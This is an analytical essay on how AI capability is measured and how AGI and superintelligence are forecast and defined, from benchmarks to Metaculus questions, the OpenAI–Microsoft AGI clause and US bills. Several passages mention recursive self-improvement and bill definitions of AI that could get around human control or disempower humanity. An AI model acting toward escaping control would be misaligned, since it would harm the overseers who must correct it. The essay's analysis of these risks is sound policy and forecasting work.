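OpenAI described how it made these estimates in an earlier study, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It uses an AI classifier to judge from the agents' sessions whether each task succeeded. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

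Leaving out uncertain cases could greatly distort the reported success rate. Suppose researchers give an AI 100 tasks, only 50 have a clear outcome, and 23 of those succeed. The reported rate is 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23 to 73 percent, depending on how many of the other 50 succeeded.

The trend has a different weakness. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as OpenAI cautioned. If agents always succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks, and monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the work, their overall success rate would rise from 30 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the actual rise came from such a shift.

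Even when the system completes a task "without intervention", a researcher still chooses the task, writes the request and decides what to do with the result. In September OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the October figures, the system finished only about a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day, so OpenAI's claim describes what the system can sometimes do.

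### From under 1 percent to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3

People take years to learn the skills needed for the first two tests. The puzzle games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) require no trained skill, and AI's record on them is the best recent evidence for generality. The foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

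In each game, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. With no instructions, the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, over several increasingly difficult levels. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help little.

The score depends on the number of moves:

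score for a level = (moves by the human baseline ÷ moves by the AI)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it gets 25 percent for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1 percent. This prevents a program from doing well by trying everything. But thinking doesn't count as a move, so the score doesn't limit how much computing power an AI uses on each move.

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, about what a player would get by finishing every level in 19 percent more moves than the human baseline. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent. Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

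The usual comparison is with humans as a group, who can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. An average participant would therefore not have solved every game, so an AI with a perfect score has done better than that person.

How much the perfect score means depends on what the adapted setup supplied. ARC Prize normally gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and it keeps results from custom-built setups off its official leaderboard because people can build part of the solution into them. In its early trials, a setup that other researchers had built raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. The part of the solution that people had put into the setup didn't carry over to the second game.

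A setup can also help in ways that seem fair. OpenAI reports that its older GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings, one that retained its reasoning and one that compacted it to save space. This is like letting a player take notes. If the November setup did only this, the 100 percent score is the better measure of what the model can do.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 used the right code numbers for the colours in those puzzles without being given them. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation made the private games quite different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

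GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on new games has not made it the most useful model. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that Astra has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and that he still mostly uses Opus 5.5.

### Why ability is so uneven

This is partly because training requires thousands of answers to be checked quickly, which programs can do in some fields but not others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warns that progress on tasks without automatic checks may not have sped up in the same way.

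Freelance work has no such check. Three judges spend about 11 minutes each on a project, or about 34 minutes in total. Judging 1,000 attempts at each of the 240 projects would take about 137,000 hours, or nearly 70 working years.

But ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks agents can do. A computer can test whether serving code runs and how fast it is, yet OpenAI's agents fail at three quarters of these tasks. They probably lack context, since the code has to fit into a large system and engineers often know things about that system that nobody has written down. Access to a company's files can make up for some of this. OpenAI found that its agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and one of the teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments has stopped doing so as a result.

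The Remote Labor Index mostly avoids this difficulty, because its designers made sure every brief had enough information to finish the project. Real employers rarely provide this much information, so a model would probably do worse in an actual job than its score suggests, at least until it learned how the workplace operates.

Agents also lack some of the expert judgement people use to recognise a wrong result. The Decoder describes a project in which agents modernised scientific software. In one case the main computing step ran 98.6 times faster. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence.

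Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task models can handle with a "time horizon", which is the time a human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

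If mistakes accumulated without being corrected, an agent that finishes 46 percent of three-hour tasks would finish about 21 percent of six-hour tasks (46 percent of 46 percent). OpenAI's figure for tasks of four to eight hours is 35 percent. Apparently, either agents recover from some of their mistakes or researchers choose more carefully which long tasks to hand over. In mathematics, an agent can test each step before building on it, which may be why OpenAI's agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem for days. In an animated video, an early mistake can go unnoticed until the client watches it.

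Visual work is another weak point, but Anthropic's scores suggest that difficulty seeing doesn't fully explain it. GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but scores only half as high on freelance projects. The robotics test ranks the four models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index. Four models are far too few to establish a cause, but controlling a robot resembles designing a building in 3D, because both require acting, looking at the result and correcting it. Mazeika and colleagues had found that agents were bad at checking and correcting their work in this way.

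### Ordinary jobs or AI research

By most definitions, an AI that can't do ordinary jobs reliably is not general, whatever theorems it proves. A model that fails 59 percent of a broad sample of paid projects doesn't appear to be AGI by the definition of either Morris and colleagues or OpenAI's charter.

People can't do most jobs either, but a person can usually learn a new trade from colleagues and a few months of practice. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current systems fall short of AGI partly because they still depend on developers to collect knowledge of each field and build a way of checking the answers. The foundation wrote this when the best score on its own test was 0.5 percent. The November results weaken the argument because the models worked out unfamiliar games as they played, though such a game takes a person 20 minutes, far less time than learning a trade.

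A client can also accept lower reliability than a definition would require. The client could let Fable 5.2 attempt a project first, spend ten minutes checking the result, and hire a freelancer if it was no good. That would save money even at a 41 percent success rate, provided the client can recognise good work.

The opposing view is that one skill, AI research, matters more than all the others. A system that is good enough at it could find better ways to train models. The new models would be even better at research, and would eventually also learn to draw floor plans and edit videos. This process is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If the argument is correct, knowing which jobs AI can't do today does little to help us predict what it will be unable to do in a few years.

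Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while people supervised. Some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself.

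In a more independent assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

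The work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up research overall. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at the usual pace, research would go twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate.

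Choosing what to work on may be one of those tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November study criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled. But they also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next version, and one of them had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

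The last step, from better AI research to competence at work that no program can check, is the weakest. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation will spread field by field, as companies decide that the data and checks are worth paying for. An automated researcher might build those checks much more cheaply, or invent training methods that need far less feedback. If it had to wait for human clients to judge the work, it would make slow progress in each field separately.

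Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1, so a gap in ordinary work can close quickly even without an automatic check. If research led by Claude produced most of that gain, the result supports the idea that AI research will close the other gaps. If Anthropic's staff achieved it by collecting thousands of examples of freelance work, the result is closer to the field-by-field progress that the ARC Prize Foundation expects. The published scores are compatible with both explanations.

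## Forecasts of AGI, superintelligence and the Riemann proof

A week before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected the problem to stay open until about 2035. Five days after the proof, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65 percent. Legg therefore doesn't think AGI is here yet, although AI has already done something that Musk treats as proof of superintelligence. Many such disagreements about dates are partly about what would count as a solution, as AGI or as superintelligence.

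### Forecasts of the proof

The Metaculus estimate had been falling fast. Mowshowitz points out that it was still in the 2040s in July 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posted by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), covers whichever problem is solved next. In November 2025 forecasters put the chance that AI would solve it at 38 percent. At that time 21 people were also forecasting when each problem would be solved. Their median date was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

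Specialists' forecasts were no better. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that, about a month before the proof, Terence Tao suggested 2050 as the date for one. Häggström also recalls that in 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Williams reports that in the thirteenth wave of this survey, the superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that at least one more Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That forecast is closer to a date of 2035 than it looks. Five problems remained after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September. If the superforecasters answered with about two months of the year left, thought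 the five equally likely to be solved, and expected the pace to stay the same, their 10 percent implies a median date of about 2032 for the Riemann hypothesis alone.

A few people were closer. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion asked him, the evening before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He says he advised against being sure of such things anymore, because OpenAI's model had already proved the 7/8 bound on the zeros. A reader of his blog had gone further and bet another reader a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. One correct bet isn't much evidence of foresight, because among thousands of readers someone will usually have predicted whatever happens.

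AI systems didn't predict the proof either. The day before the announcement, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general models like Claude were about six months behind them. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Even the Metaculus date of mid-2035 implied a chance of about 0.9 percent for any 40 days, assuming that the chance of a proof is the same every day and reaches 50 percent by that date.

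Claude later said its biggest mistake was ignoring the fact that someone had asked the question. People seldom ask for the probability that the Riemann hypothesis will be proved within 40 days unless something has happened. A human forecaster would probably have wondered why anyone was asking. Alexander thinks it is still unclear how far AI forecasters' success extends to less traditional questions, of which this was an example.

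### Old entries and thin markets

Many Metaculus users enter a date and don't return for months, so the published median lags behind their current views. Mowshowitz thinks that for this reason their real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 forecasters entered 2045 in the spring and never returned to the site, while the other 40 now expect a proof in 2029. The median is still 2045, but if just 11 of those 60 update to 2029, it drops to 2029. So some of the fall from the 2040s to 2035 may reflect people returning to the site rather than a gradual change in what they believed.

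Old entries can also make two forecasts of the same event conflict. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a 58 percent chance, and the site kept displaying that figure after the question had closed and they could no longer update it. But in November 2025, 61 forecasters on another Metaculus question predicted the next solution in September 2031, with only a 25 percent chance of one before October 2028. The first group turned out to be right.

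The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by questioning its panel in waves, so that all participants answer at about the same time. It sometimes repeats a question, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where panellists revisited one from the first wave, in summer 2025. But a wave's forecasts are out of date as soon as something important happens, and in autumn 2026 that could take less than a week.

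Markets respond faster because anyone who spots an outdated price can profit from correcting it, but this works only if enough people trade. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, had 16 traders. They put the chance of no proof at 75 percent, a proof by humans and AI together at 20 percent, one by AI alone at 3 percent and one by humans alone at 1.7 percent. If there was to be a proof, the traders picked the right kind of author, but with so few of them, one person with spare play money could have moved any of these numbers.

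On a real-money market, the price of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 in the week of the Riemann announcement. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier price was too low. He also thinks the market's 16 percent for a verified solution in the 37 days left of 2026 is too high, and its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

The prices fit together badly. A constant daily chance that gives 50 percent by the end of 2027 gives only about 6 percent for the first 37 days, and one high enough to give 16 percent in 37 days would give about 85 percent by the end of 2027. The prices could be consistent if the labs were about to announce a proof they already had, and if the problem would look much harder without one. More likely, some traders were excited and others had not yet traded on the later dates.

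The jump also shouldn't be attributed entirely to the Riemann proof, because in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP and VNP differ. A trader in P versus NP might reasonably have learned more from those. Aaronson now calls P versus NP the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about, and wonders how much longer it will remain unsolved.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain forecasters are. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a median of December 2035 for a Millennium problem, but its 17 forecasters put 26.5 percent on dates before 2030 and 7.3 percent on dates after 2069. The median is the date by which they considered a solution as likely as not, so a solution in 2026 would have surprised them less than "2035" suggests.

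### What counts as solving the problem

That question has far stricter conditions than most. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish its proof. AI has now solved two Millennium problems, but neither result clearly qualifies because people guided the work on both.

The Metaculus rule's journal condition is also a problem because, read strictly, it would exclude an AI that did exactly what Grigori Perelman did. He posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. The Clay institute awarded him the prize anyway, in 2010. The condition made sense when peer review was the normal way to find out whether a proof was right, but several independent checkers had accepted the Riemann proof in Lean within days. VentureBeat reports that the Clay institute still lists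 the hypothesis as open.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used the loosest wording. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. An AI that supplied one important lemma to a human team could meet that condition. The same experts expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when they answered. They had more modest expectations than the heads of AI companies.

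| Forecast | Condition | Does the Riemann proof meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a week before the proof: about 2035 | Somebody settles the hypothesis | Yes |
| Superforecasters: 10 percent by the end of 2026 | Somebody solves another Millennium problem | Yes |
| Expert panel: 60 percent by 2040 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | Yes |
| Manifold: 25 percent by 2028 for any kind of proof | Experts accept the proof and a prestigious journal publishes it | Not yet |
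| Metaculus: December 2035 | AI solves a Millennium problem independently and a journal publishes the proof | No, because Alpöge took part |

The panel's condition is easier to meet than the strict Metaculus one, so a forecaster should expect it to be met earlier. Yet the panel's forecast of a 60 percent chance by 2040 is, if anything, slightly later than the Metaculus median of December 2035. The difference between the groups, experts in one case and 17 self-selected forecasters in the other, must have outweighed the large difference in wording. Comparing different groups therefore can't show how much a definition matters. A cleaner test would be to ask the same people about both wordings on the same day.

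Alexander complains that prediction sites cover only a small range of questions and that the results often depend on technicalities in the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast has come true. Someone who bet on Manifold that there would be no proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 could still win if journals are slow to publish one, so such a win would not be evidence about what AI can do.

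### What counts as AGI

Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, but no proof checker can settle them. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. His "full AGI" could also do what the most exceptional people have done, such as creating a new theory in physics. For many years he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about half. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November he moved this forecast to an earlier date after holding it for nearly two decades.

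Legg's new figure of 65 percent implies that he does not believe minimal AGI already exists, since he would otherwise have to give 100 percent. Musk maintains that proving the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show superintelligence. If so, AGI also exists, because any superintelligence can do what people typically do. Legg and Musk therefore can't both be right, unless they define AGI or superintelligence differently. Legg's figure also leaves a 35 percent chance that AI will still fall short of ordinary people in some important respect more than 13 months after it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

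Demis Hassabis, who runs the company where Legg works, expects AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, dates this forecast to October 2026, which puts AGI in about 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala also writes that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had said three to five years. Other outlets quote him giving longer periods in January and February, so it's unclear how much his forecast has changed. Hassabis made the October forecast before the Riemann proof, and Legg made his after it.

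Legg's date sounds earlier, but he and Hassabis may not disagree. Hassabis's AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's, so it resembles Legg's full AGI. Someone could consistently expect minimal AGI in late 2027 and Hassabis's version in 2029. Reporting both as forecasts of "AGI" would make the two colleagues appear to disagree about the speed of progress.

The best-known Metaculus question about general AI replaces such descriptions with four tests, which a single system must pass:

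- It holds a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and they can't reliably do so.
- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.
- It answers at least 90 percent of the questions in a large exam covering dozens of subjects, and at least 75 percent in each subject.
- It solves at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems, of the kind that employers use in interviews, at the first attempt.

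At least some people can do each of these tasks, and none is a research problem. The robot task is probably the hardest for current systems, which still often fail with simulated robots. An AI could therefore solve every remaining Millennium problem and still not count as a general AI by these rules, because it failed the robot task. That failure would not matter under the definitions of Morris and colleagues, which exclude physical tasks.

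Exact tests let people agree on whether a system has passed, but they make poor definitions, because developers can reach the exam score and the programming score without the broad ability those scores are supposed to indicate. When Metaculus users wrote this question, a system that could do all four seemed bound to be capable of much else. That is harder to believe now, after several years of models that do very well on exams but poorly at office work.

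During 2025, the median date for this question was in the early 2030s. In November of that year, 21 forecasters on the same website gave 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. People on the site therefore expected the system with the model car more than 20 years before the proof, but they got the order wrong.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Another Metaculus question is how many months will pass between AGI and superintelligence. For this question, a system counts as superintelligent if it can do everything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best person in each field. The 2021 date holds human ability fixed for the comparison, as the 2010 date does in Genewein and colleagues' definition. But a system that only equalled the best person in every field would qualify, so the standard is lower than theirs or Bostrom's.

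The number of months between AGI and superintelligence depends as much on how AGI is defined as on how superintelligence is defined. A forecaster might expect an AI with the abilities of a typical person in December 2027, one with the full range of human abilities in December 2029, and one that equals or beats the best human at everything in December 2030. The gap is 36 months if the first counts as AGI, but 12 if only the second does. The same beliefs about the technology can therefore suggest that society has either three years or one year to prepare after AGI.

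*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, defines its key stages by four successive milestones instead of the term AGI. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the mental work in AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at that work. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario reaches the first milestone in March 2027 and the last around the end of that year.

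None of the scenario's milestones involves proving a theorem. The first three are all about AI research, since the scenario assumes that automating research produces everything else. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't show that AI has reached any of those three, and OpenAI's published success rates suggest that its agents had not reached even the first by mid-October 2026. OpenAI's target for a supervised AI researcher is March 2028, several months after a superhuman one is working with little supervision in the scenario.

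The group's later AI Futures Model, from December 2025, calculates dates from assumptions about quantities such as computing power and the effect of automation on research. At its release, it put full automation of coding a few years later than the scenario had. Its first milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It also adds a milestone just below superintelligence, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

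The model also replaces the vague "much better" in the definition of superintelligence with a ratio. The system's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. If a median professional scores 50 on some task and the best person scores 80, a superintelligence needs 140. This makes "much better" precise, provided that the scale has equal steps. However, nobody could score 140 on an exam with a maximum of 100, and the difference between two proofs of hard theorems isn't measured in points.

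Aaronson reports that many of the smartest people he knows expect recursive self-improvement within 12 to 18 months. Häggström expects that within months the best systems will be good enough at research to start this process. These forecasts resemble the earlier steps in *AI 2027*, and a person can share them without believing that any current system is generally intelligent.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
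|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the mental work people typically can | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025 | AI is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Around the end of 2027 |

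Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress as well as about definitions, since their dates don't get later as the conditions get harder. Amodei set a higher bar than Legg but gave a window that opens within weeks, and *AI 2027* places superintelligence earlier than Hassabis expects AGI. The last two forecasts are older, and their authors may have changed their minds since.

### How much the proof should change a forecast

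Alexander says AI forecasters have yet to master conditional forecasts, such as how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins an election. People find them hard too. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later compiled the Riemann proof, made one informally in 2024 when he said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that jobs for mathematicians would then be the least of our problems. Such an AI now exists, and whether his conclusion follows depends on what else it is likely to be able to do.

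Suppose that before the proof, an observer gives a 20 percent chance that general superintelligence is near, say within three years. She thinks AI would produce a proof in 2026 with probability 0.3 if that is true and 0.1 if it isn't. After seeing the proof, she should believe that superintelligence is near with probability

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 43 percent.

Her estimate more than doubles, even though a proof was unlikely either way. But the result depends heavily on the second probability, the chance of a proof if superintelligence is not near. If that were 0.2, her estimate would rise only to 27 percent. If it were 0.3, a proof would be equally likely whether or not superintelligence is near, and her estimate would stay at 20 percent.

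Dividing the 80 percent into two cases shows where the second probability comes from. In one, AI excels at problems whose answers a program can check and is mediocre elsewhere. In the other, it is weaker even at mathematics.

| What is true | Before the proof | Probability of a proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| General superintelligence is near | 20% | 0.3 | 43% |
| AI excels only where programs can check answers | 20% | 0.3 | 43% |
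| AI is weaker than either of these | 60% | 0.033 | 14% |

These numbers give the same 43 percent as before, but they also show that the proof has nearly ruled out the third possibility and left the first two equally likely, as they were beforehand. Someone who starts with 20, 70 and 10 percent instead, because the year's earlier proofs had already made narrow excellence look like the obvious explanation, would move only from 20 to 22 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore agree about every detail of the proof and about the first row of the table, and still end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of two.

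More theorems won't settle their disagreement if they are equally likely under the first two possibilities. Results on ordinary work are more informative. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If the first observer thinks such a result is three times as likely when superintelligence isn't near, it cancels the effect of the proof and returns her to 20 percent. She can count it only if her starting figure didn't already reflect it. The freelance score came out 11 days before the proof, but the order of the evidence doesn't affect her final estimate.

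Some people explain the early proof by saying that the problem must have been easier than it looked. Häggström considers most such explanations "cope" and quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence. Soares grants that the hypothesis may have been easier to prove than expected, but adds that radically more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected.

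In the example, the objection raises the probability of a proof when superintelligence isn't near, which weakens the evidence. Soares replies that the difficulty of mathematics and the difficulty of AI research are correlated. If they are, superintelligence is more likely to be near in a world where the Riemann hypothesis is easy, and the two probabilities can't be equal. Häggström supports this by arguing that mathematics has much in common with AI research, as do programming and cybersecurity, where AI has also improved enormously over the past year.

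The argument is reasonable but leaves open how closely the two difficulties are linked. The link could easily be strong for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics and weak for the rest, which would put the ratio between 1 and 3.

Legg's revision from 50 to 65 percent raised his odds of minimal AGI before 2028 from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. If the Riemann proof were the only reason, he would have to consider the proof about 1.9 times as likely in a world where minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as in one where it doesn't. A ratio of 3 would have raised his forecast to 75 percent. But he had many other results to consider, including those of his own company, so the proof probably accounted for only part of the change.

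Metaculus users' forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was nine years too late. They had also expected general AI to come first and the proof decades later, so at least part of their mistake was about which abilities AI would acquire early. Correcting that part means expecting solutions to problems like P versus NP sooner, but it gives no reason to expect a robot to finish the model car sooner. Moving the dates for AGI earlier by a similar amount would be right if the forecasters had underestimated AI in every area.

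## Where contracts, bills and treaties put the line

The two sides of a contract need a shared definition of AGI, as does a court deciding whether someone broke the law, while forecasters can each use their own. OpenAI and Microsoft made rights worth billions of dollars depend on the arrival of AGI from 2019 until April 2026, when they dropped the arrangement. That September, two members of Congress announced a proposed ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Read literally, their definition would probably cover AI systems that people already use.

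### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause over the next seven years.

At first, the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, and its wording is vague for a contract. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board had an interest in the decision, because a declaration would have freed the company from obligations to its largest investor.

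A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which The Information described in December 2024, defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", although "able to generate" still requires a prediction. But profit doesn't measure the depth or breadth of a system's abilities. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and its search engine is not considered AGI. A narrow system that designed a few very successful drugs might also meet the condition, while a general system might miss it if competitors sold the same abilities at low prices.

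The figure makes more sense as a business term. Once the early investors could expect to receive everything they were due, they would lose little if their rights ended. The companies had agreed to define AGI as the point when Microsoft would have received a sufficient return on its investment.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until the panel's verdict, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would also end with the verdict. If that share had been a hypothetical $10 billion a year, a verdict at the end of 2026 instead of 2029 would have saved OpenAI $30 billion. The panel would have had no accepted test to cite when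 lawyers for the two companies challenged it.

The same agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, a quantity the two companies could measure.

As far as is publicly known, the panel never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. Dates and a payment cap now set the limits that AGI used to set. When OpenAI released Astra in September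 and suggested that AGI might have arrived, the remark therefore put no payments at risk, though a year earlier it could have started a dispute over billions.

### What different texts mean by superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The text accompanying the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the demand in a draft bill on data centres.

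The petition's definition is close to Bostrom's. It compares AI with every individual human but not with organisations, so it is easier to meet than the one by Genewein and colleagues. A petition can leave "significantly" and "essentially all" undefined because nobody will go to court over it, but a legislature that copied the wording would have to define both.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a few weeks earlier. Under their bill, an AI is a superintelligence if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

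- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

AGI usually means a system that matches humans across most tasks. The senators define superintelligence as that plus autonomy and a threat to human control, so a system could qualify without being better than people at anything. The condition about control would be the hardest to apply. It contains both "potentially" and "plausibly", so a developer could almost never prove that a system doesn't meet it.

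The duties in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill apply to anyone who develops an AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the system meets this definition. Such a developer must join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who doesn't comply may not release the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The vague definition does affect what the programme studies, because the programme would assess whether the systems it tests could become superintelligent. It would also prepare options for the government, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, calls the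 bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small issues.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Under the definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI is a superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

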